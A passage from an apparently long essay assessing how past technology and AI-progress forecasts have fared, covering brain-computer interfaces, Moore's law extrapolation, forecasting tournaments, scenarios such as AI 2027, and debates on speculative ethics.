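| 2026 | 230 | 128 million | at least 3,100 |

The figure for 2020 comes from a paralysed man at Stanford who imagined writing by hand while electrodes recorded from his brain. A computer turned the signals into text at 90 characters a minute. The last figure comes from a woman in San Francisco who had lost her speech after a stroke. In 2023 a team reported decoding her attempts to speak at 78 words a minute, with about a quarter of the words wrong. A group in Davis later got about 97 percent of words right with another patient, but at less than half that speed. People normally talk at around 150 words a minute.

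The straight line was about four times too low for 2020, and the constant growth factor was about 2,000 times too high. Nordmann was right that these devices would not match speech by then, but less right about the obstacle, because the researchers did not have to learn how thoughts correspond to brain activity in general. They recorded from areas that control the hand or the mouth, and trained neural networks to recognise the movements the patient was attempting. Faster computers helped, so progress in computing did spread to another field, though much more slowly than the curve implied and only for a few volunteers with implants.

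The enthusiasts' date of 2020 does not follow from Nordmann's figures. If the devices improved 20-fold every four years, they would have overtaken speech in about 2012. They would catch up in 2020 if they doubled every two years, as in Moore's law. Nordmann doesn't say who made the calculation, but someone seems to have borrowed the rate from computing.

The starting figure is also doubtful. Nordmann gives no source for it, and in a 2002 review Jonathan Wolpaw and colleagues put the best rates then achieved at 10 to 25 bits a minute. If devices went from 25 to 40 by 2006, growth at the same rate would bring them to about 207 by 2020, instead of 1.4 million. Two data points also give no way to estimate the error, which is wide even for trends with decades of data.

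Nordmann's second example was the "lab on a chip", a device that runs many chemical tests on a drop of blood. Visionaries expected a second Moore's law that would transform diagnosis, and ethicists worried that doctors would soon be telling patients about incurable diseases long before symptoms appeared. Nordmann answered that doctors already had more measurements than they could use, and that more would not help without advances in pathology and physiology.

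Nordmann has done better here. The American company Theranos promised to run hundreds of tests on a few drops of blood and was valued at about $9 billion, but its own device could handle only a small fraction of them, and a jury convicted its founder of fraud in 2022. Small cartridges have succeeded at narrower jobs, such as detecting tuberculosis in about two hours. In 2025 American regulators cleared the first blood test to help diagnose Alzheimer's disease. It needs a laboratory machine and is meant for people who already have symptoms. It came out of decades of research into the proteins involved, the kind of advance Nordmann said would be necessary.

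### Hardware or software

Moravec recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought the computers of the early 1970s were already fast enough. McCarthy joked that the field lacked two Newtons and three Einsteins. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, similarly thought that software was the biggest bottleneck. Because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, he considered hardware extrapolation a poor guide to when human-level AI would arrive. He said he would be surprised to see it within three decades, but gave it a better than even chance before 2100.

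One forecast he had in mind came from a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky assumed that computing speed doubles with every two years of work, and that AIs as able as people start doing the work. They take two years to double their own speed, then one year, then six months, and since 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to 4, their speed becomes infinite after four years. Yudkowsky predicted that this would happen in 2021. He later marked the essay obsolete and gave up the argument from hardware.

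Kurzweil would have agreed with part of Chalmers's objection. He called brain-like hardware "necessary but not sufficient", and proposed to get the software by scanning a human brain and copying its design. He expected scanning to improve exponentially too, so his plan for the software relied on a second extrapolation, from a field with a much shorter record than computing.

The AI progress of the 2020s partly supports each side. Developers used neural networks rather than copying a brain. Researchers had known how to train such networks since the 1980s, and the networks became far more capable as developers gave them more computing power and data. OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 had much the same design as its predecessor but was more than 100 times as large, and it could do many things the smaller model could not, as Moravec would have expected. But both models used the transformer, which was then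 only a few years old, and better algorithms have since reduced the computing needed for a given result. Chalmers was right that AI needed new ideas, but it needed fewer than he seems to have thought. His thirty-year expectation looks too slow, since AI systems already write software and find new mathematical results with fourteen of those years left.

Comparing a computer with a brain also left out the computing needed for training. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ calculations, which would have taken Moravec's home computer, at 100 trillion a second, about 100 years. Moravec had foreseen this difficulty. He wrote that supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful would train robots at the factory, and customers would then run copies on modest machines. A computer 1,000 times as fast would have trained GPT-3 in about five weeks.

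He did not foresee how much people would pay for computing. He argued that nobody would tie up a $20 million computer to make one artificial human when there were millions of natural ones, so AI would have to wait for cheap hardware. But if a trained system can be copied, as he stressed, the cost of training it is spread over every copy. A chart of computing power per dollar could not have shown that companies would now spend billions of dollars on computers for AI, or that the computing used in the largest training runs would grow much faster than chips improved.

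In a 1998 exchange with Moravec, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), the economist Robin Hanson objected to the theory that researchers' hardware set the pace of progress. If it did, he asked, wouldn't giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest speed things up? Apart from the firing, this roughly describes what happened, as a few companies with enormous computers came to lead the field.

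### Judging progress by one's own lifetime

Nordmann argued that technology was not accelerating by comparing his life with that of his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s. In her lifetime, electric light, cars, aircraft, antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer arrived, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 percent. Nordmann, born in 1956, had seen computers improve and the contraceptive pill spread, but little else he considered as important. He said that biotechnology and nanotechnology had not affected his life at all, and that deaths from cancer and stroke continued "practically unabated".

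The comparison is a fair warning against assuming that everything speeds up, but it measures progress only by what a person notices. The age-adjusted American death rate from stroke fell by about 70 percent between 1970 and 2008, when Nordmann wrote. Better control of blood pressure and less smoking caused much of the decline, and neither looks like an invention that a grandchild would list. Nordmann's experience was also a poor guide to what came next. In 2020, biotechnology companies produced the first mRNA vaccines, which hundreds of millions of people received within about a year.

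Adams wrote that before he was six, he had seen four impossible things become real: the ocean steamer, the railway, the telegraph and the early photograph. He generalised from this experience that impossibilities no longer stood in the way of technical progress.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a more careful case for slow progress in *The Singularity Is Far*, a blog post answering Kurzweil. He agreed that the past century had changed the world dramatically, but thought progress in transport, energy and other fields had since slowed. He had also worked in AI as a student, partly on football-playing robots, and came away thinking the field was exciting but had a very long way to go. If forced to guess, he would have said human-level AI was many centuries or even millennia off, though he allowed for surprises.

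Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking ignorance for knowledge, and that human-level AI felt far away because nobody yet knew how to build it. Flight and atomic energy, he wrote, had looked fifty years off or impossible even when they were five years off. Wilbur Wright's 1901 guess is a good example. Yudkowsky had also come to think that Moore's law couldn't be used to predict when AI would arrive, so by his argument neither Kurzweil's date of 2045 nor Aaronson's estimate of centuries was justified. This seems right for 2008, when nobody had measured a trend in what AI could do, but it is not a reason to ignore such a trend once there is one.

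### Do these disputes rest on views of history?

Fisher and Severini, two researchers at Georgetown University, argue that disagreement about whether AI will transform society is mostly of this kind. They call the two camps transformationalists and sceptics, and think that what divides them is less a matter of technical fact than their answers to three questions:

- Can something that isn't alive be intelligent, and could people tell if it was?
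- Over what span of time is it reasonable to make technological predictions?
- Will innovations outrun the bottlenecks that hold them back, keep pace with them, or fall behind?

In their view, no scientific proof can settle these, so the debate needs historians and philosophers as well as engineers. They also warn that believing that AI is inevitable can help bring it about, because companies and governments that believe this will race to be first. Nordmann had said much the same about chipmakers and Moore's law.

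Their history largely bears them out. Kurzweil's argument rests on a view of the past, which he traces back to the first living cells. His best-known opponent, the forecaster Theodore Modis, used much of the same data but saw the middle of an S-curve where Kurzweil saw an exponential. Sceptics can also trust their favourite curve too much. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to American internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 percent. Fisher and Severini report that use has since passed 90 percent.

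That example also suggests the best reply to them. Modis had stated a quantity, so the evidence could show that he was wrong without anyone first having to agree with him about the shape of history. The more precisely people say what they expect of AI, and when, the more of their dispute evidence can settle.

People can also expect human-level AI without believing that all technology grows exponentially, a claim Fisher and Severini list among the things one has to argue. Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the result would be AI. He allows centuries for this, so ordinary scientific progress would be enough. He sets aside whether such a system would truly be intelligent and defines intelligence by behaviour, because a machine that acts like a superintelligence would transform the world whatever was going on inside it. His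 argument doesn't support a date in the next decade, which would require evidence about AI itself.

History matters more when asking what AI would do to the rest of technology. Fisher and Severini cite a 2020 study, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which found that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years. Sceptics can take this as a sign that progress will slow. If AI multiplied the world's research effort by a thousand and could do every part of the work, it would offset about 130 years of this decline. It would offset much less where research has to wait for a clinical trial or a new factory.

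## How forecasts of AI progress have fared

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A program solved a long-standing problem in algebra in 1996 and an IBM computer beat the chess champion in 1997, so the predictions were off by about thirty years. Two later predictions also failed to come true on time. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, and in 1967 Marvin Minsky wrote that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating AI within a generation.

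Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined 95 predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, of when human-level AI would arrive. They found the predicted dates little better than random guesses. Even excluding dates beyond 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' predictions and 27 years for non-experts'. More than a third of the predictors expected AI 15 to 25 years after the time of writing, and predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern as those whose dates had not yet passed. If people had been tracking real progress, the expected wait should have become shorter over the decades.

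Research on expertise helps to explain this. Experts judge well when they repeat similar tasks and soon learn whether they were right, but nobody has ever had feedback on the date of human-level AI. Minsky and three others, who all knew computers as well as anyone at the time, wrote the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name. They thought ten researchers could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. Armstrong and colleagues think this would have looked like the most reliable estimate of its time, but it was badly wrong. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider to the field, wrote in 1965 that its early successes would give way to unexpected difficulties, and they did. But Armstrong and colleagues chose famous cases, which tend to leave out outsiders who were wrong about AI, because they seldom become famous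 for it.

They also distinguished problems that need only grind, meaning steady work and money, from problems that need insight. People can predict progress on the first kind fairly well, with Moore's law as the extreme case. The second kind needs a new idea, which could come at any time. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. They argued that if building AI required such an idea, forecasts of when it would happen should allow for much larger errors.

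### The 2022 tournament

By the 2020s forecasters were making the opposite mistake. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Four of its questions concerned what AI would be able to do within a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what then happened:

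| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. If the four questions had been independent, the chance of all four results would have been about 3 in 100,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But the table is better evidence of one large mistake than of four separate ones, because all four results depended on how fast language models would improve, and a forecaster who misjudged that was likely to get every question wrong.

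Unlike their forecasts of AI progress, the forecasters' predictions for green technology were too optimistic. For 2024, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and green technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for green technology. On questions in the experts' own fields, the two groups were about equally accurate.

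Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that continues the current trend. Even the median of all the forecasts, which was much more accurate than a typical individual, was no more accurate than the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. So the result doesn't mean that extending a trend would have predicted the Olympiad medal, since there was hardly any trend to extend in 2022.

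The most accurate forecasters disagreed about the more distant future, so one cannot simply adopt their views. Accuracy on the short-range questions had almost no correlation with how dangerous people thought AI would be by 2100.

### Enthusiasts in 2025

A survey by the website AI Digest had much better results. In it, 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most had heard of the survey through X or the site's newsletter, and half of them expected machines to be better and cheaper than human workers at every task by 2030. The research group Epoch AI analysed their answers:

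| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
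| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecast for FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks, because some people answered after OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best score to 24 percent. Still, the group's forecasts were roughly right for most of the tests, with some too high and others too low. People who expected human-level machines only after 2030 did about as well as those who expected them sooner. A person can expect scores to rise quickly and still think they are weak evidence of when machines will replace workers.

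The forecasters did worse on what would happen outside the laboratory. Many seem to have multiplied revenue by two or three, a normal rate for a fast-growing company, but it grew almost fivefold. Part of the problem was that their starting figure of $4.7 billion was several months old. Even so, tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion gives only $19 billion. They also expected the public to become much more worried about technology than it did, and gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological and nuclear risk from its models from medium to high, which it did.

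### The expert panel and Todd's comparison

As AI has advanced, surveyed researchers have moved their forecasts earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for machines that outperform people at every task came 13 years closer, to 2047, between two surveys a year apart. In the later survey, the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Employers would need some time to adopt such machines, but 69 years is a long time for that. Small changes in wording can also move the answers by 10 or 15 years, so the surveys are of limited use for planning around a particular decade.

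The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) questions the same people repeatedly to separate changes of mind from changes in who replies. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. In the eighth round, in June 2026, the panel returned for the first time to a question from the first round, on how much AI will affect society by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes this round, in which members also gave dates for human-level AI.

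The wording of questions has also caused trouble here. One question asked members of the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel to predict the panel's own later verdict, rather than to say how likely they thought an event was. According to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it corrected its report after the answers were found to have been misread.

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from several groups, including his colleagues on the panel, with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and Todd thought only slightly, because what they expected in six months tended to arrive in six to 18.

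Some of the misses were large. Most of the panel expected that by the end of 2026, AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person three hours, with 80 percent reliability. AI reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two passed $100 billion by July. Todd's forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2026 was 32 percent, higher than most. The best score was already 40 percent at the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Months before Todd joined the panel, the AI Digest group had forecast 40 percent for the end of 2025, so he did worse than people who had less information.

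He blames two errors. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new. He also read the scores on the wrong scale. On many tests, going from 2 to 4 percent takes about as much progress as going from 10 to 20. One way to allow for this is to convert a score into odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one, and assume the odds double at each step. A score of 2 percent then rises to 4, 8, 14, 25, 40, 57, 72 and 84 percent. Someone who saw only the first step and kept adding two points would expect 18 percent after eight steps. This is the usual underestimate of exponential growth, in a slightly different form because no score can exceed 100.

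Todd's kind verdict on company leaders needs some qualification. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks some of the most prominent public predictions and counts one success, the Olympiad medal, among the five it has settled. The four failed predictions were that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, and that by the end of 2025 AI would write 90 percent of code, agents would join the workforce and AI would be smarter than any human. Five predictions chosen for their prominence can't establish a success rate. The code prediction was early but not foolish, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies. The radiologist prediction, which was about jobs more than abilities, is the furthest off.

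### Grading stories about the future

Forecasters can also write a scenario, a detailed story of one course events might take. Each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true, though the conjunction fallacy can lead people to think otherwise. Graders therefore usually judge a scenario's claims one by one or check whether events are happening as fast as it predicted.

In August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, which describes the progress of AI year by year. A reader who went through the story in 2025 found 35 claims to mark:

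| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The share of Kokotajlo's claims that were right fell from 78 percent for 2022 to 44 percent for 2024, as one would expect of predictions further ahead. His estimate of the computing used in the largest training run of 2024 was close, but he wrongly predicted that excitement about chatbots would fade that year. He was more accurate about technical matters than about their effects on society. This is a remarkable record, but the scoring was rough, since it took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. Some claims, such as "the hype is building", would have been hard to get wrong. The reviewer also changed several scores after talking to Eli Lifland, who was soon to publish another scenario with Kokotajlo.

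That scenario was *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming at a leading company in 2027, and superintelligence follows by the end of the year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, compares the first months of the story with reality. It estimates how fast each quantity moved relative to its speed in the story. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the story came out, and the story has a company reach $500 billion in June 2025, about two months later. OpenAI got there in October, after about six months, so on those dates its valuation moved at roughly a third of the predicted pace. Its revenue, at about $20 billion a year, was slightly ahead of the $18 billion in the story. Averaged over the different kinds of prediction, progress was about 65 percent as fast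 as predicted.

The decisive year of the story runs from about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 0.65 times the story's pace, the same events would happen about 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. The graders put them later, between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expect the growth of computing and research staff to slow down.

The authors graded their own predictions, and the result depends on several of their choices. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Counting all 15 equally would have raised the average from about 65 to 75 percent, but they thought this gave computing too much weight. They had also drawn one graph incorrectly in 2025. AI's ability to complete long programming tasks was improving at 66 percent of the pace on that graph, but at 104 percent of the pace on a corrected version. They disclosed all this and preferred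 the less flattering average, but an outside grader could still have reached a noticeably different number from the same evidence.

By July 2026 their estimate had risen to about 75 percent of the story's pace, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70 to 90 percent. If the 65 and 75 percent estimates were measured the same way, progress must have run at about 90 percent of the story's pace in the last six months to raise the average from 65 percent over the first nine months to 75 percent over all 15.

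Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, have been less certain about dates than its title may suggest, and they have revised their forecasts in both directions. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) reports that during 2025 Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could outdo the best programmers slipped to late 2029, and Lifland's to early 2032. In April 2026 both moved their medians about a year and a half earlier, after AI's performance on long tasks improved faster than they had expected. By August, Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a 10 percent chance that it would come before June 2027 and a 10 percent chance that it would come after October 2070.

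FutureSearch's forecasters had worked on the original project and found the story far-fetched. A year later, one of them was struck by its parallels with real events and moved his date from 2032 to 2031. The best parallel is that in the story an AI becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to program, which is how Anthropic explained the hacking ability of its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026. FutureSearch also makes looser comparisons, such as between a company in the story sidelining employees who sympathise with AI safety and the Pentagon labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk. It admits it can't measure how many details were right.

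Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) relies more openly on extrapolation. He estimated that the computing power used to train the largest AI systems was growing about 3.2-fold a year, and that better algorithms were adding another 3.2-fold gain. Multiplied together, these made a tenfold gain each year and a 10,000-fold gain over four years. From this he judged that AI might do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

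A scorecard from mid-2026 rates three of Aschenbrenner's eight main predictions as on track, including the growth in computing and in investment. It rates four as undecided and one as wrong, his prediction that freely available models would fade as American companies kept their methods secret. Chinese developers instead released free models only months behind the best. Some readers dispute this verdict because a gap of months can still matter a good deal. Even so, Aschenbrenner did well where he extrapolated a measured trend, and his clearest miss was a guess about how companies and their rivals would behave.

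### Stories against trend lines

Nobody has run a clean test in which some forecasters write stories, others extend trends, and both then answer the same questions from the same information. The nearest comparisons give mixed results. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5 percent. The AI Digest group's forecast for the end of the year was also too high. *AI 2027* predicted 2025 revenue better than people who multiplied by two or three, but its later revenue forecast was also too low. It put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when, according to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year.

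The comparison is also muddled because the stories contain trends. Lifland and colleagues now prefer to forecast the automation of programming from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In a simple version of their model, uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the doubling takes five months, and that a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI once uplift reaches 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. These would take about 21 months, which would put the milestone in May 2028.

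This extrapolation requires a good deal of judgment. A study by the evaluation group METR put uplift at between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought its method underestimated it. In a survey, Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift at about 4. Starting from 1.04 moves the date to the spring of 2030, and starting from 4 moves it to the autumn of 2027. The threshold of 20 comes from imagining a company deciding whether to keep its programmers, not from a trend.

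People who agree to extrapolate a trend may still disagree about which trend to use. Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes that the length of software tasks AI can complete half the time has doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every three to four months since 2024. Over two years, doubling every seven months produces 11-fold growth, and doubling every four months produces 64-fold. Todd's habit of guessing in between, which Harvey and Reimers also saw in their experiments, would have been wise if the faster pace had turned out to be temporary.

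Armstrong and colleagues suggest testing a trend by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the trend would have survived. They thought Moore's law would survive most such changes as long as technological civilisation and perhaps free markets did. The acceleration of 2024 looks more fragile. It came around when developers learned to train models to reason at length before answering, and if they had learned this two years later, the acceleration might have started later too. This exercise helps a forecaster decide what to watch, though it doesn't produce a forecast.

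The record doesn't show whether stories or trend lines predict better, but it is evidence against the common practice of lowering forecasts of steep trends towards what seems normal. Forecasters who did this underestimated AI progress on most of the measures here, though the same caution would have improved their forecasts for hydrogen.

### Mathematics and a change of mind

Hardly anyone foresaw what AI would do in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem as hard as a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven for which an American institute offered $1 million each, was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a more optimistic forecast. Its median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040, which is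 about 6 percent a year if the chance is the same every year. In September 2026, about a year after the panel answered, an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis.

Todd had put the chance at 7 percent by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that require a new idea. This is very close to the distinction between grind and insight, which turned out to be a poor guide in mathematics. AI systems can try enormous numbers of approaches and connect results from distant fields, so they achieved through persistence results that people had assumed would need inspiration. A forecaster who had extrapolated from the FrontierMath scores, without asking whether the problems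 needed insight, would have been less surprised.

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that AI would equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind partly because of reports that AI was already speeding up research at the leading companies, and partly because of the results in mathematics.

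It can be reasonable to change one's mind this much. Suppose that someone began the year giving a 20 percent probability to very fast progress. Suppose also that a Millennium problem had a 30 percent chance of falling to AI that year if progress was very fast, and a 3 percent chance if not. Once AI has solved one, the probability of very fast progress is

0.2 × 0.3 / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.03) = 0.71.

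People usually choose numbers like 30 and 3 after the event, when it is easy to find ones that justify the new view. A forecaster who writes the numbers down beforehand can't choose them this way.

Patel's inference also depends on AI research being like mathematics. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that there is little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium problem without these abilities, and that AI companies need them even less. Mathematicians want theories that help them understand, and solve conjectures partly for that reason, while a company wants a training method that works, whether or not anyone understands why.

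That argument is strong on what companies want but weaker on how fast they can get it. A computer can check a formal proof cheaply, but testing whether a training method works at full scale may take weeks on a very expensive machine. Patel also still has some of his earlier doubts. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says he has argued for a year and a half that today's models are less productive because they lack basic abilities to learn, and that it is wrong to think a system like GPT-6 can already automate office work.

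### Doubts about speed

Williams calls his position "responsible AI scepticism". He accepts that AI is improving rapidly, that optimists have a better record of forecasting what AI can do, and that nothing in principle stops machines from matching people. His doubts are about speed and scale. He expects AI to improve itself more slowly, and to change the world more gradually, than its keenest advocates think. One of his reasons is that extraordinary things rarely happen, so a forecast of the largest transformation in history needs extraordinary evidence.

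The same reasoning would have produced poor forecasts about the Olympiad medal and the Millennium problems. It has worked better for the economy, where most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now. Williams's doubts about how quickly AI will transform society are therefore better supported than his doubts about how quickly it will improve. His concession on abilities also answers part of Hattiangadi's charge that forecasts of smarter-than-human AI by 2030 are baseless. There is now a measured record to base them on, though it covers forecasts about narrower abilities a few years ahead.

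In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20 percent chance that AI will surpass every human expert through an explosion of self-improvement before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 percent. They disagree mainly about whether AI could keep making itself much better with a fixed stock of computers and real-world data. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence that it could. His median date for full automation is 2040.

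He also seems to have moved closer to the optimists. An earlier conversation with him and Tamay Besiroglu was titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. In it they compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, which required changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities as well as more horsepower. That argument can still hold after a great deal of progress in mathematics, because it concerns everything else that has to change.

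Both men also made predictions for 2027. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games shop, and control a robot that folds laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated that year. Their disagreement about 2029 will be harder to score, because either outcome alone would be weak evidence about whose judgment to trust in future. If no explosion has happened by then, Erdil will have given that outcome only 1.6 times the probability that a 50 percent forecast gave it. If one has happened, the 50 percent forecast will have given it 2.5 times the probability that Erdil did.

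## What imagined futures do to present decisions

People already act on forecasts for 2040, though nobody can check them until then. They fund research, pass laws and choose careers because of machines that don't exist. Philosophers, historians and sociologists have described several ways an imagined future can distort these decisions, and failing to imagine something can do just as much harm.

### When "if" turns into "when"

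Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, criticised the way ethicists were discussing nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. One of his cases is the hope that it will let doctors stop people from ageing. The reasoning goes wrong gradually:

1. Someone makes a reasonable conditional statement: if people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder.
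2. Others find the question interesting and debate it, without going back to the "if".
3. Because serious people are debating its ethics, the treatment seems to be on its way.
4. Anyone who doubts that the research will succeed now appears to be letting people die, so there seems to be a duty to support it.

None of these steps makes the treatment more likely. Nordmann calls the mistake "foreshortening the conditional", and he found it in newspapers too. In 2006 *The Guardian* said that routine brain implants within 30 years were not far-fetched, on the grounds that this was the most conservative scenario under debate. Nordmann points out that the newspaper did not base this on the views of brain scientists or medical researchers.

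He contrasts this with global warming, where people first checked whether the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it, instead of starting with the ethics of life under water.

Nordmann partly constructed the ageing example himself, since he quotes nobody who accuses doubters of murder. The closest is the longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey, who said he saw no difference between preventing deaths through medicine and preventing them by defeating ageing. That claim is about how valuable success would be, and it could be true even if success is unlikely.

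Nordmann worries mainly that ethical attention is scarce. Ethicists who devote it to machines that read thoughts have less left for deep brain stimulation, which uses electrodes to relieve tremors or depression and can also alter a patient's mood. *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* makes the same criticism of the ethics of brain science, but it accepts unrealistic examples more readily in basic moral philosophy, where they are used to test principles meant to hold even in extreme circumstances.

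The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that the focus on speculation was a distraction. Ethicists who refused to consider speculative scenarios would leave scientists without guidance and have to abandon some of the most important work in ethics. She thought they should instead ask where their attention would do the most good. A severe enough harm can be worth preparing for even when it is very unlikely. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* adds that speculation can bring up values and questions that people would otherwise miss.

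Roache is right that a low probability is not enough reason to ignore a scenario. But her approach still requires some idea of how likely each scenario is, and people lose track of that when they stop treating the scenario as hypothetical. Nordmann's alternative is for ethicists to examine the visions behind research that already has funding, so that they need not judge which scenarios are plausible. But funders can be misled by a vision too, and this method would miss any danger that nobody is paying to study.

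Nordmann also criticized the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2006 that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI made a big assumption, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann called the prospect incredible and accused Bostrom of treating an uncertain outcome as if it had even odds. Bostrom had only asked people to consider human-level AI by 2050, and twenty years later it is much easier to believe.

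### When a promise becomes a duty

People can also feel obliged to pursue a future because others are pursuing it. Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argued that promises about a technology turn into requirements. Engineers tell a funder that a technique has a future, and the funder pays for research. Competitors fear falling behind and start their own projects. Each company then takes the others' projects as evidence that the technique matters, and eventually managers who stay out have to explain why.

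When Van Lente studied membranes for filtering liquids and gases, one interviewee took his visit as further evidence that the technology must be worth taking seriously, because someone at a university was writing its history.

A technology can fail even when people feel obliged to develop it. Van Lente also studied the worldwide race for high-definition television. European governments and manufacturers started work on an analogue system in 1986, largely because Japan already had one. They gave up in 1993, after American engineers had shown that digital television would work better.

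Moore's law is a famous example of a promise that an industry kept. Disco and van der Meulen (2009) describe how it guided decisions. Laboratories compared their progress with the predicted figures and worked harder when they risked missing a date. Companies used the law to decide whether to develop products that needed better chips, and governments subsidised firms that might fall behind.

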